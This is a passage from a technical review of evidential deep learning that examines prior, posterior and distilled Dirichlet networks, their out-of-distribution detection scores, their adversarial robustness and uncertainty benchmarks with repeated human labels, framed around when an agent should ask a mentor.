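| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.2 | 89.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 95.7 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 95.7 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 84.8 | 78.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 100.0 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 57.8 | 76.5 |

In the last row, the prior network did little better than chance, and much worse than an ensemble trained without OOD examples. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the classifier and the choice of OOD training data, not to the loss. They may be right, but the designer of a real system cannot choose OOD training data to match inputs that nobody has anticipated.

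Charpentier and colleagues state this objection more generally. The loss constrains the pseudo-count only on the two training sets, so the pseudo-count can take any value on other inputs. The total evidence over all possible inputs is also unbounded, so it can far exceed the number of training examples.

They tested this with networks trained on handwritten digits, using Japanese characters and pictures of clothing as OOD data. They also fed in the same pictures with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, which should be very easy to detect. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, based on the pseudo-count.

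| Network and its OOD training data | Characters | Clothing | Characters, unscaled | Clothing, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network, random noise | 53.8 | 72.2 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Prior network, clothing | 78.1 | 100 | 9.1 | 87.5 |
| Posterior network, none | 94.6 | 97.2 | 100 | 100 |

Training on clothing made the prior network perfect at detecting clothing but helped less with characters. The scores near 9 are close to the lowest possible in this test, so the network assigned more evidence to almost all of these inputs than to real digits. Random noise is a poor choice of OOD data, and a broad collection of pictures would probably have done better. But the clothing-trained network also failed completely on the unscaled characters.

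Detection also depends on the network's architecture. Shen and colleagues trained a prior network on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, as Malinin and Gales had, but its AUROC on house numbers was only 72.6. They traced such conflicting results to batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals using averages over each batch of examples. Removing these layers improved detection, but most large image networks use them, so this is a serious practical limit.

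### Density in place of OOD data

The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) separates Dirichlet networks that need OOD data in training from those that do not. Posterior networks do not need it, because they base their pseudo-counts on estimated density. An encoder network maps the input to a point, and the pseudo-count for each class is the number of training examples in that class times the class's estimated density at that point. The density comes from a normalising flow, which uses a series of invertible transformations to turn a simple bell curve into a more complicated shape. The total evidence is limited because the density still integrates to one.

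Charpentier and colleagues removed one component at a time to see which mattered. On the tabular dataset of sensor readings, the complete network scored 88.7 at OOD detection. Removing the flow lowered the score to 31.2, while replacing the evidential loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it only to 82.6. Most of the success on this dataset therefore came from the flow's density estimate.

The density was less helpful on photographs. An experiment with four encoders used CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and house numbers as the OOD data. It compared how well OOD data could be detected from the pseudo-count, which was designed to measure ignorance, and from the highest class probability in the network's averaged prediction, a measure of confidence that any classifier provides. The pseudo-count scored between 57.7 and 77.7, and the class probability did better with every encoder, scoring between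 72.2 and 80.2.

The number of dimensions is part of the difficulty. If the examples of a class follow a standard normal distribution in H dimensions, the density at its centre is (2π)^(−H/2). For a class with 5,000 examples, the most typical input has a pseudo-count of 796 in two dimensions, 20 in six and 0.08 in twelve. The encoder can compensate by packing the class more tightly, but the pseudo-count then depends on the scale of the internal space as well as on the data. Densities are also harder to estimate in many dimensions. Charpentier and colleagues found that too many internal dimensions reduced performance, and they cite earlier work in which a flow applied directly to pixels could not distinguish CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers.

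A space with few dimensions has the opposite problem. The encoder learns to keep the features that separate the training classes and may discard those that would distinguish unfamiliar images. Shen and colleagues trained a posterior network with a two-dimensional internal space and plotted the encoded images. The density model gave high uncertainty to the empty regions, as intended, but the encoder had mapped the OOD images to the same regions as the ordinary ones. The limit on total evidence does not prevent this, because it applies to the internal space, where different images can share a point.

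### Evidential networks as energy-based detectors

If the pseudo-count does not measure ignorance, the good detection scores need another explanation. Shen and colleagues compare the networks to an existing OOD detector built on an ordinary classifier. Such a classifier produces a positive number b_k for each class and divides by the sum to get probabilities. The detector ignores the division and uses the sum itself, through an energy score of −log Σ b_k. Its training loss combines cross-entropy with penalties that push the energy down on ordinary data and up on supplied OOD data. Each part has an evidential counterpart:

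| | Energy-based detector | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of class k | b_k / Σ b_k | α_k / S |
| Detection score | −log Σ b_k | −log S |
| Goal on ordinary data | Energy below a chosen limit | S near 1/λ |
| Goal on OOD data | Energy above a chosen limit | S near K, if the training includes OOD data |

With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, the energy should be about −9.2 on ordinary images and −2.3 on OOD images. The designer sets both values, which is consistent with the proof that the evidential target is fixed in advance.

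To test whether the Dirichlet mathematics adds anything, Shen and colleagues replaced the evidential loss with the squared difference between log α and the log of the target parameters, which does not involve beliefs or probabilities. The networks detected OOD and ambiguous images about as well as before.

They also varied λ, using CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and house numbers, clothing, TinyImageNet and corrupted CIFAR-10 images as the four OOD sets. The average AUROC fell as λ rose from 0.0001 to 0.1. Since a smaller λ means a larger pseudo-count at the optimum, tuning λ for OOD detection will produce a network whose reported epistemic uncertainty on familiar inputs is almost zero, however few examples it trained on.

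Their comparison of complete methods used the same OOD sets. The table shows the AUROC of mutual information. Belief matching, the method whose loss comes from variational inference, uses neither OOD data nor a density model.

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Original evidential network | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
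| Posterior network | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Prior network | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |

A later posterior network with one density for all classes scored between 14.9 and 26.3, far below random guessing, but using a measure of flatness raised this to between 54.6 and 69.7. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, belief matching and the prior network both averaged 70.6, and the posterior network averaged 67.3. Neither training on OOD data nor modelling density gave a clear advantage.

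This is odd because toy data gave the opposite result. With three clusters of points in a plane, belief matching could not distinguish the region containing the data from its surroundings, while the networks that used OOD data or a density model could. The energy comparison does not fully explain this either. It fits prior networks best, since they have a term that raises the energy on OOD data, but belief matching detects OOD photographs better without such a term. One plausible explanation is that image networks learn features specific to their classes, and an unfamiliar picture produces little evidence because it activates these features only weakly. If so, the ability to detect OOD photographs would come mostly from the image networks and not from the evidential loss.

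### Small deliberate changes to the input

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested whether changes too small to notice could make prior networks, posterior networks and the original evidential network mistake OOD images for familiar ones. Three of them had also worked on the posterior network. They searched for small changes to the OOD images that made the Dirichlet less flat. The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, by the maximum size of the change.

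| Network | No attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 81.8 | 60.5 | 40.7 | 23.3 | 21.8 |
| Original evidential | 80.3 | 58.2 | 46.5 | 34.6 | 28.0 |
| Prior | 54.4 | 40.7 | 30.7 | 19.5 | 16.5 |

With the standard test sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 house numbers, guessing would score about 28 and the worst possible ranking would score 15.4. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 pixel values, moves each value by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of this size pushed the posterior and prior networks' scores below that of guessing. Attacks that made ordinary images look unfamiliar had a similar effect, and an agent under such an attack would ask its mentor far too many questions.

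Kopetzki and colleagues also used attacks that aimed only to change the predicted class, and tested whether a model's uncertainty could reveal the altered images. With equal numbers of altered and original images, guessing scores 50 and the lowest possible score is 30.7. The posterior network scored 42.1 for attacks of size 0.5 and 31.2 for attacks of size 4, so at size 4 it was more certain about nearly every altered image than about the originals. It did much better on the sensor readings, where it detected the largest changes almost perfectly.

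Training on altered examples only partly helped. Kopetzki and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common result. This guarantees that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the result. At the lowest noise level, a normally trained prior network correctly identified 83.2 percent of ordinary images with such a guarantee, but only 3.7 percent of OOD images. After training against attacks on its uncertainty, the figures were 1.1 and 99.2 percent. Posterior networks trained with random noise were more balanced, at 63.3 and 93.4 percent, but no method made a network equally robust on both kinds of image.

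Malinin and Gales had reported a more encouraging result. They used altered images as the OOD data and trained a prior network to classify them correctly but with a wide Dirichlet, so that an attacker has to change the class without raising the uncertainty. After 1,000 steps of attack on CIFAR-10, their measure of the attacker's success at doing both was 0.25 for the prior network and 0.5, the maximum, for the other defences. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. This shows that a prior network can learn to recognise a kind of attack that its designer has anticipated, but provides little evidence about other kinds.

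Later tests had mixed results. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) found that small changes quickly degraded the uncertainty estimates of DUQ, another single-pass method, on OOD images, so the weakness is not specific to Dirichlet networks. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* reports that adversarial training of evidential networks is sensitive to the strength of the penalty on wrong evidence and can become ineffective. In *AEGIS* (2026), however, an evidential classifier had consistently higher entropy on altered images than on clean ones across several types of attack. The paper interprets the increase as epistemic uncertainty, but the entropy of the averaged prediction measures total uncertainty, so it cannot show whether the epistemic or the aleatoric part rose.

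*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) is the most direct attempt at a repair. It compares existing adversarial training methods and finds that several raise accuracy under attack while worsening the uncertainty ranking, which leaves more confident mistakes. Its own method searches for the change that most distorts log α and trains the network to keep log α stable. If no component of log α moves by more than 0.1, for example, the pseudo-count changes by at most about 10 percent. On CIFAR-10, this gave a better combination of accuracy and ranking than the earlier methods. But the score it uses to reject predictions is again the entropy of the averaged prediction, which depends only on the Dirichlet's mean. The improvement is useful for selective prediction, though it provides no evidence that the pseudo-count measures ignorance.

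### What a good ranking is worth

Sournac and colleagues acknowledge the proofs against evidential losses but respond that the scores often rank inputs well in practice. Jürgens and colleagues concede that a good ranking is enough for OOD detection. An AUROC of 97.5 from a single pass through one network is useful for filtering out unusual photographs, regardless of what has been proved about the pseudo-count.

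The benchmarks make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because about half or more of the benchmark inputs are OOD. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of OOD inputs and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of in-distribution ones. If one input in a thousand is OOD, 100,000 inputs produce 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. An agent that consulted its mentor at every alarm would waste 98 percent of its questions, unless some of the in-distribution inputs were also worth asking about.

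Detection also has one property that a deference rule needs, which is that uncertainty should fall as inputs become familiar. If the agent asks about snowploughs and adds the mentor's answers to its training data, snowploughs become familiar. But because the usual losses have a fixed target, the agent would stop asking at that point, even if it had not yet learned what to do about snowploughs.

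## Repaired and distilled evidential networks

Several groups have tried to repair evidential networks, some to make them more accurate and others to give them a sounder theory. For an agent that has to decide when to ask a mentor, it matters whether the repaired network's epistemic estimate falls as the training data grow, and whether that estimate measures something with a statistical meaning, such as how much the network's predictions would vary between training datasets. Most repairs achieve neither. The main exception is to train many ordinary networks and compress, or distil, their disagreement into one.

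### Examples that teach the network nothing

Evidential networks can be much less accurate than ordinary classifiers. In *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, Pandey and Yu (2023) report that one evidential network reached 36 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost 40 percent lower than a softmax classifier. They attribute the gap to the step that turns the network's raw outputs into evidence. Evidence cannot be negative, so the network passes each raw output o through a function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), softplus (log(1 + e^o)) or the exponential (e^o).

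Training changes a raw output in proportion to the slope of this function. At o = −1 the slope is 0 for ReLU, 0.27 for softplus and 0.37 for the exponential. At o = −5 the slope is still 0 for ReLU and about 0.007 for the other two. Pandey and Yu prove that an example with zero evidence for every class has no effect on the network's weights, whatever its label. A softmax classifier doesn't have this problem. With two classes and both raw outputs at −5, it predicts 0.5 for each class and receives a strong correction.

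This would be a problem for an agent that asks for help, because it would ask about inputs for which it has little evidence, and it learns least from the labels of those inputs. It could ask about snowploughs repeatedly and hardly benefit from the answers.

The usual penalty on evidence for wrong classes makes things worse, because it pushes examples toward this zero-evidence region. Pandey and Yu therefore add a term to the loss that rewards evidence for the correct class:

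−(K/S) × log(evidence for the correct class)

They treat K/S as a constant when computing the gradient. With the exponential function, the term then increases the correct class's raw output with a gradient of size K/S. This size is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when a ten-class network has 90 units of evidence.

This lets the network learn from every example, but it does not make the pseudo-count a measure of how much the network has learned. The term depends on one label and the network's current output, not on the size of the dataset. It also always pushes the evidence up, so the evidence still has no finite optimum for an input whose label never varies.

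The follow-up, *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, extends the repair to a wider family of functions and tests it on four image datasets, on learning from a few examples and on restoring damaged pictures of faces. It fairly describes its work as "orthogonal" to research on what evidential uncertainty means.

### The Fisher and relaxed variants

In the form Shen and colleagues give, the Fisher variant multiplies the squared error for each class by a weight that shrinks as the class gains evidence, from 1.64 with no evidence to 0.01 with a hundred units. Another term in the loss rises with the evidence, which discourages the network from accumulating too much.

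The fixed-target theorem does not cover this loss. Shen and colleagues argue that the network still fits an arbitrary target, though possibly a better one, because training does not represent uncertainty about the network's weights. They do not derive the target, so their result is weaker than the theorem. But the loss for a given label and output does not depend on the size of the dataset, so there is no obvious reason for the uncertainty estimate to fall as the dataset grows.

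The original network adds 1 to each class's evidence, so the total prior strength W equals the number of classes. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the relaxed variant lets the designer tune W and reports the uncertainty as W/S, where S is the total evidence plus W. With ten classes and 40 units of evidence, lowering W from 10 to 2 reduces the uncertainty from 0.2 to about 0.05. Tuning W may improve detection, but it also gives the designer another way to change the reported uncertainty.

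It is also hard to tell how much either variant improves detection. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and house numbers as the OOD data, Tang and colleagues report an AUROC of 80.4 for the original evidential network and 85.2 for the Fisher variant. Shen and colleagues report the reverse order, with 96.2 for the original and 91.3 for the Fisher variant. The original network's score differs by 16 points between the two papers, which is more than the gain reported for most repairs. Differences in architecture and penalty weight probably explain these discrepancies.

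### New derivations of the loss

Tang and colleagues derive a loss from variational inference. They treat the class probabilities as hidden variables with a flat prior and train the network to approximate their posterior. The resulting loss is the familiar squared loss plus a KL penalty, which now applies to the evidence for all classes, including the correct one. This fixes a fault they had identified in the original network, where evidence for the correct class could grow without limit.

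However, the fixed-target theorem covers any squared loss with a penalty on the whole Dirichlet. For a fair coin, the target is a bell curve with a standard deviation of √λ/2, where λ is the weight of the penalty. Tang and colleagues use λ = 0.1 on one dataset, which gives a standard deviation of 0.16, about the same as a Bayesian's uncertainty after seven or eight flips. The network's uncertainty should be the same even after a million flips.

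They also prove a bound on the gap between the network's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. The bound tightens with the square root of the number of examples, but it concerns only the loss, and a network with no gap can still output a fixed pseudo-count. They conclude from the same bound that adding 1 to the evidence is optimal. But the bound loosens as the added number grows, and they consider only numbers of at least 1, so 1 is optimal because it is the smallest number allowed.

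Their network also has a new last layer. It learns a typical feature vector for each class and bases the evidence on the angle between this vector and the input's features, so unusually strong features don't add evidence. On CIFAR-10, the complete method had an accuracy of 92.3 percent and an AUROC of 93.6 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. The AUROC was 82.5 with the penalty alone, 81.5 with the new layer alone, and 33.3 with neither. The gain was larger on microscope images of blood cells. Tested against three other kinds of medical image, the new network scored between 72 and 77. The original evidential network scored between 15 and 43, which means it usually rated the unfamiliar images as more familiar than the blood cells.

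These are real improvements in detection, but a test on road scenes is less convincing. When Tang and colleagues added artificial rain and fog to 1,000 images, their network's average uncertainty rose from 0.41 to 0.58, while that of the better of two rival methods rose from 0.25 to 0.31. They interpret the larger increase as better detection and suggest alerting the driver when the uncertainty passes a threshold. But the scale of the uncertainty values depends on each method's settings, and the difference between two averages does not show how much the values for the original and altered images overlap.

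Liu and colleagues aim to unify the variants in a generalised Bayesian framework, where each method is defined by its prior strength, the weight it gives each label, and its training objective. The original, Fisher and relaxed networks are all special cases. Their own version shrinks the prior as evidence accumulates and changes the label weight during training. In each pass through the data, the weight is a constant divided by the sum of the average pseudo-counts from all passes so far. If the average stays near 100, the weight after ten passes is about a tenth of what it was after one. The target therefore does change, but it falls with each further pass through the same data.

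Against house numbers, their version raised the area under the precision-recall curve to 92.6, from 85.0 for the relaxed variant, though its results varied much more between runs. Against CIFAR-100, it scored 85.4, below the relaxed variant's 87.7. Liu and colleagues also found that their uncertainty measure moves together with mutual information and variance, but all three are computed from the same Dirichlet and shrink as its pseudo-count grows. When they corrupted the images, an ensemble's epistemic estimate followed a different trend. This fits their concession that the measure leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights.

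### The softmax classifier as an evidential network

In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) instead replace the outer loss with the simpler inner loss, which scores only the Dirichlet's mean. They prove that for smooth losses the difference between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/(S + 1). Cross-entropy needs a separate proof, which gives a similar result as long as the correct class's probability stays away from zero.

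The approximation matches the value of the loss well, but the inner loss includes no target for the pseudo-count. The relaxed variant simplifies in the same way by dropping the variance term from the squared loss.

Hayta and colleagues also prove that every softmax classifier fits their framework. If one treats the exponentials of its raw outputs as Dirichlet parameters, the mean of the Dirichlet is the classifier's prediction. However, this gives the pseudo-count no meaning. Raw outputs of (2, 0) and (7, 5) both give the first class a probability of 0.88, but their pseudo-counts are 8 and 1,245.

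They compared the losses on recordings of 30 spoken words. Each network could decline to answer when it was uncertain, with the threshold set so that 99.9 percent of its answers were correct. The table shows the percentage of all recordings that each network answered correctly at that threshold, with uncertainty measured by either the entropy of the prediction or K/S.

| Network | Entropy | K/S |
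|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 88.4 | 62.0 |
| Softmax classifier with KL penalty | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| Evidential, outer log loss with KL penalty | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Evidential, outer log loss without penalty | 75.6 | 47.1 |
| Evidential, inner log loss without penalty | 83.6 | 83.6 |

The total uncertainty of an ordinary classifier gave the best result. The penalty improved K/S a great deal, but entropy still did better. As Hayta and colleagues acknowledge, the test covered one dataset with no unfamiliar inputs. It therefore provides little evidence about ignorance.

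The identical scores in the last row have a simple likely explanation. If all the evidence goes to one class and every other parameter stays at 1, then

K/S = K/(K − 1) × (1 − p̂)

where p̂ is the predicted probability of the favored class. With 30 words, K/S is almost exactly the probability that the network assigns to the other 29. In such a network, the supposed measure of ignorance is just another measure of total uncertainty.

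### Distilling many networks into one

According to Shen and colleagues, evidential networks go wrong because they rely on a single trained model and leave out the uncertainty about which model is right. They propose generating many models, recording each one's predictions for every training input, and training a Dirichlet network to give these predictions a high likelihood. This network learns from a spread of probabilities for each input, so the argument about single labels does not apply to it.

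Suppose a hundred networks assign "rock" an average probability of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation is Beta(12,12), which has a pseudo-count of 24. If more data halve the standard deviation, the pseudo-count rises to 99. When the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, as it is for simple averages, halving it takes four times the data. The pseudo-count then grows roughly in proportion to the dataset, as a real count of evidence would.

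Earlier methods distil an ensemble trained from different random starts, or repeated passes through one network with dropout. Shen and colleagues add a bootstrap version, which is meant to imitate retraining on fresh data when only one dataset is available. They draw 100 random subsets, each with 80 percent of the training data, train an ordinary classifier on each and distil the classifiers. They soften the predictions at the start of distillation and gradually remove the softening, which keeps training stable.

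This method does better on both questions. Its target is the variation in predictions between subsets of the data, and its mutual information fell in experiments as the training set grew. Shen and colleagues have not proved that it falls to zero, but they expect a proof to be possible under conditions where the networks' predictions become normally distributed around the truth.

The size of the estimate may be wrong, because subsets with 80 percent of the data share most of their examples and so differ less than fresh datasets would. For a simple average, the standard deviation between such subsets is half of that between fresh datasets of full size, which would make the pseudo-count about four times too large. Differences in the networks' random starts would add some spread. Rescaling could correct for the overlap, but someone would first have to compare the result with a reference distribution.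 In the experiment with taxi trips, bootstrapping recovered no more of the variation than an ordinary ensemble did.

On CIFAR-10, the distilled networks had these AUROCs for mutual information:

| Source of the predictions | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |
| Ensemble | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
| Dropout | 89.1 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 90.3 |

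The bootstrap version averaged 94.9, barely above the 94.3 of belief matching, a standard evidential method with a fixed target. Scores on this benchmark therefore differ little between a network whose uncertainty falls with data and one whose uncertainty does not. The advantage was clearer on CIFAR-100, where the distilled ensemble averaged 75.7 and the best standard evidential methods averaged 70.6. Shen and colleagues report that the bootstrap version also did well there. Distilled dropout averaged only 58.8, so distillation alone does not guarantee a good result.

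In selective prediction, the ensemble and bootstrap versions again did better on both datasets. Shen and colleagues ranked the answers by total uncertainty, since either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty can lead to a wrong answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the quality of the distilled predictions than for the split between the two kinds of uncertainty.

The method requires training a hundred networks before distillation begins. Shen and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 networks and found that more networks improved detection, especially on CIFAR-100. After distillation, each prediction takes one pass, so the method keeps the speed that led people to adopt evidential networks. But an agent that learns from its mentor would have to retrain the hundred networks and distil them again before its uncertainty reflected the mentor's new answers. Dropout takes much less computation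 because it needs only one network to generate the predictions, but it gave the worst scores.

A distilled network also inherits the errors of the networks it learns from. If all hundred networks classify a rock as a plastic bag with high confidence, the distilled network learns a high pseudo-count for that wrong class. If wider networks disagree less without being more accurate, the distilled network also learns their lower disagreement.

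Distillation can add its own errors. Each training image belongs to about 80 of the 100 subsets, so most of the networks were trained on its label, and their predictions may vary less than they would on a new image. Distilling on held-out images would avoid this. Unless the distillation set includes unfamiliar inputs, the distilled network is not trained on how the 100 networks' predictions differ for such inputs, and has to extrapolate as other evidential networks do.

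Finally, one Dirichlet cannot represent every pattern of disagreement. Suppose half the networks give "bag", "rock" and "animal" the probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the other half give 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Their probabilities differ for "bag" and "rock" but not for "animal". A Dirichlet has a single total pseudo-count that controls the spread for all its classes, so the distilled network's output must also include some uncertainty about the probability of "animal".

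## Benchmarks of many methods and tests with repeated human labels

Researchers who propose an uncertainty method usually choose their own tests and the methods to compare it with, and the same method can score very differently from one paper to the next. A benchmark that runs many methods on the same tasks is a fairer comparison. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen methods, including the original evidential network and the posterior network, and ran them on thirteen tasks with ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Their main aim was to test whether any method gives separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in practice.

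### Estimates that rise and fall together

Twelve of the methods output a second-order distribution, so the entropy formulas can split their uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Mucsányi and colleagues compared how the two parts rank the images, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. The researchers concluded that the formulas fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

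They anticipated the objection that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may really be correlated. ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a network should know less about the ambiguous ones. To estimate how much correlation is unavoidable for this reason, they took a version of the ImageNet labels with several annotators per image and correlated the annotators' disagreement with the models' epistemic uncertainty. The correlation was at most 0.45. They also found that the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier had a correlation of only 0.15 with the estimate from the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes.

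The estimates were also not very good at their separate tasks. For almost every method, the best score's correlation with annotator disagreement was only 0.37 to 0.46. The Mahalanobis detector was best at identifying artificially corrupted photographs, but it was the only method with access to such corruptions during tuning, and its advantage disappeared at the next higher severity level.

In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, evidential networks were unusually good at predicting which of their own answers were wrong, but they were also less accurate. Their advantage disappeared when each method could abstain on its most uncertain images and was scored by its accuracy on the rest. A network can predict its errors well because many of them are obvious, and still be less useful than a network that makes fewer errors.

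For nine of the thirteen tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 correlated with the ranking on ImageNet at 0.5 or less. Much of the evidence on evidential networks comes from CIFAR-10, so this is a reason for caution about that evidence.

### Different measures for different tasks

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that no uncertainty measure is best for every task. They recommend the 0/1 measure for active learning, where the learner chooses which examples people should label, because a label helps most where plausible models disagree about the most likely class. They recommend mutual information for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection more cautiously, because the task depends on which unfamiliar images are chosen.

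A larger benchmark in *probly*, a software library by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), complicates the advice on active learning. Choosing which examples to label by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing by epistemic uncertainty on tabular data, and at least as well on CIFAR-10. On the tabular data, no method beat an ordinary network trained by labeling the examples where its two most likely classes were closest in probability. Most methods didn't even beat an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples. Ensembles did well on CIFAR-10, but mostly because they were better classifiers to begin with.

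The two results don't conflict, because the 2025 paper compared epistemic measures with one another. But the newer result weakens the usual argument that an active learner should request labels for the points where its epistemic uncertainty is highest. Hofman and colleagues leave open whether the principle or the estimates are at fault.

Evidential methods did badly in the same benchmark. On ImageNet, the original evidential network and the posterior network did worse than a single ordinary network at selective prediction and were among the worst methods at OOD detection.

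### What repeated labels make measurable

None of these benchmarks measures regret, which is the expected loss of a prediction minus that of the best possible prediction. Regret depends on the true outcome probabilities, and a single label gives very little information about them. CIFAR-10H has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which is enough for a usable estimate of those probabilities.

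Suppose 45 of 50 people call a picture a cat and five call it a dog. The benchmark then takes 0.9 and 0.1 as the true probabilities. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, its regret under log loss is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.45) = 0.29 nats

Under squared loss the regret is 0.245, and under 0/1 loss it is zero, because the network still names the likelier animal.

Fifty votes leave some sampling error. With two plausible classes, a network that output exactly the right probabilities would still show a regret of about 0.01 nats. That is small compared with the average of 0.34 nats that Paplhám and colleagues measured for one fully trained network. With five votes, the error could exceed 0.1 nats.

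They tested fourteen methods from the *probly* library on three datasets with repeated labels: CIFAR-10H, DCIC and APPA-REAL. DCIC is a suite of image collections from fields such as microscopy, plankton research and tree identification. APPA-REAL contains photographs of faces, with several people's guesses of each person's age. In the regret task, each method sets aside the images with the highest epistemic estimates, and the score is the average true regret on the remaining images over all possible cutoffs. The score is rescaled so that 0 means the method orders the images as the true regret does, and 1 means a random order.

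Selective prediction works the same way but counts the whole expected loss. For example, if annotators split evenly between cat and dog on one image and the network predicts the same split, its expected loss is 0.69 nats and its regret is zero. If every annotator sees a cat in a second image and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, its expected loss is 0.60 nats, all of it regret. Selective prediction sets aside the first image first, whereas the regret task starts with the second.

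### The best possible score for each task

Paplhám and colleagues write down the ideal score for each of these tasks and show that a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not perform best on every one. The tasks therefore do not all measure the same epistemic uncertainty.

| Task | Ideal score for an input x |
|---|---|
| OOD detection | Density of x in the OOD data divided by its density in the ordinary data |
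| Active learning, one label at a time | Expected fall in the retrained model's error over all inputs |
| Selective prediction | Expected loss of the current model at x |
| Regret task | Regret of the current model at x |

The result for OOD detection is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For any given rate of false alarms, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio of OOD density to ordinary density catches as many OOD inputs as possible. This ratio does not depend on what the network has learned about labels. If snowploughs make up 40 in a million ordinary images and 1 in 100 OOD images, their ratio is 250, even after the network has learned to classify them perfectly.

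For active learning, write R(D) for the model's expected loss after training on the data D. The ideal score is

R(D) − E_y[ R(D ∪ {(x, y)}) ]

where the average runs over the labels that x might receive. Noise in the outcomes contributes equally to both terms and cancels, so the score is the expected fall in regret, averaged over all inputs. A bizarre image may have a huge regret of its own and still score near zero, because its label teaches the model nothing about other images. Computing the score exactly would mean retraining the network for every candidate image and every possible label, so in practice people approximate it.

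For an exact Bayesian learner, mutual information is both the expected regret under log loss and the amount one label would reveal about the model's parameters. But learning about the parameters does not necessarily lower the error.

Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem in which they could compute every ideal score exactly. The curve oscillates quickly in one region, has very few training points in another and is very noisy in a third. They used each score to select a fifth of the inputs. The sets for selective prediction and regret shared 26 percent of their combined inputs, and the set for selective prediction shared at most 1 percent with any other set.

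### How the methods rank

The rankings of methods also differed between tasks on real networks. The table shows how closely the ranking by regret matches the rankings on other tasks. The first column compares two training runs of the regret task. The loss is log loss for the image classifiers and absolute error for the age predictions.

| Dataset | Regret, second run | OOD detection | Active learning | Selective prediction |
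|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.93 | 0.18 near, 0.04 far | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| DCIC, median | 0.71 | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| Treeversity#6 (part of DCIC) | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.92 | 0.64 near, 0.47 far | −0.08 | 0.92 |

("Near" OOD images resemble the ordinary ones, as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10. The DCIC median leaves out three of the eight datasets, on which the regret ranking changed too much between runs.)

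With fourteen methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be unlikely by chance, so 0.18 is compatible with either no relation or a moderate one. Training noise doesn't explain the low correlation, since the regret ranking on CIFAR-10H hardly changes between runs. The result is less firm under squared loss, where the correlation with far OOD detection was 0.22 when Paplhám and colleagues averaged regret over the images that a method kept, and 0.53 when they divided by the total number of images instead.

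The ranks of four methods on CIFAR-10H make the disagreement more concrete:

| Method | Near OOD detection | Active learning | Regret, log loss | Regret, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| DDU | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| SWAG | 11 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Original evidential network | 5 | 3 | 1 | 13 |

DDU estimates the density of the training data in the network's internal space, which is close to what OOD detection calls for. On DCIC it had the best average detection score but came fourteenth of fifteen methods on regret, barely ahead of a random order. (SWAG samples networks from the weights that training passes through near its end.)

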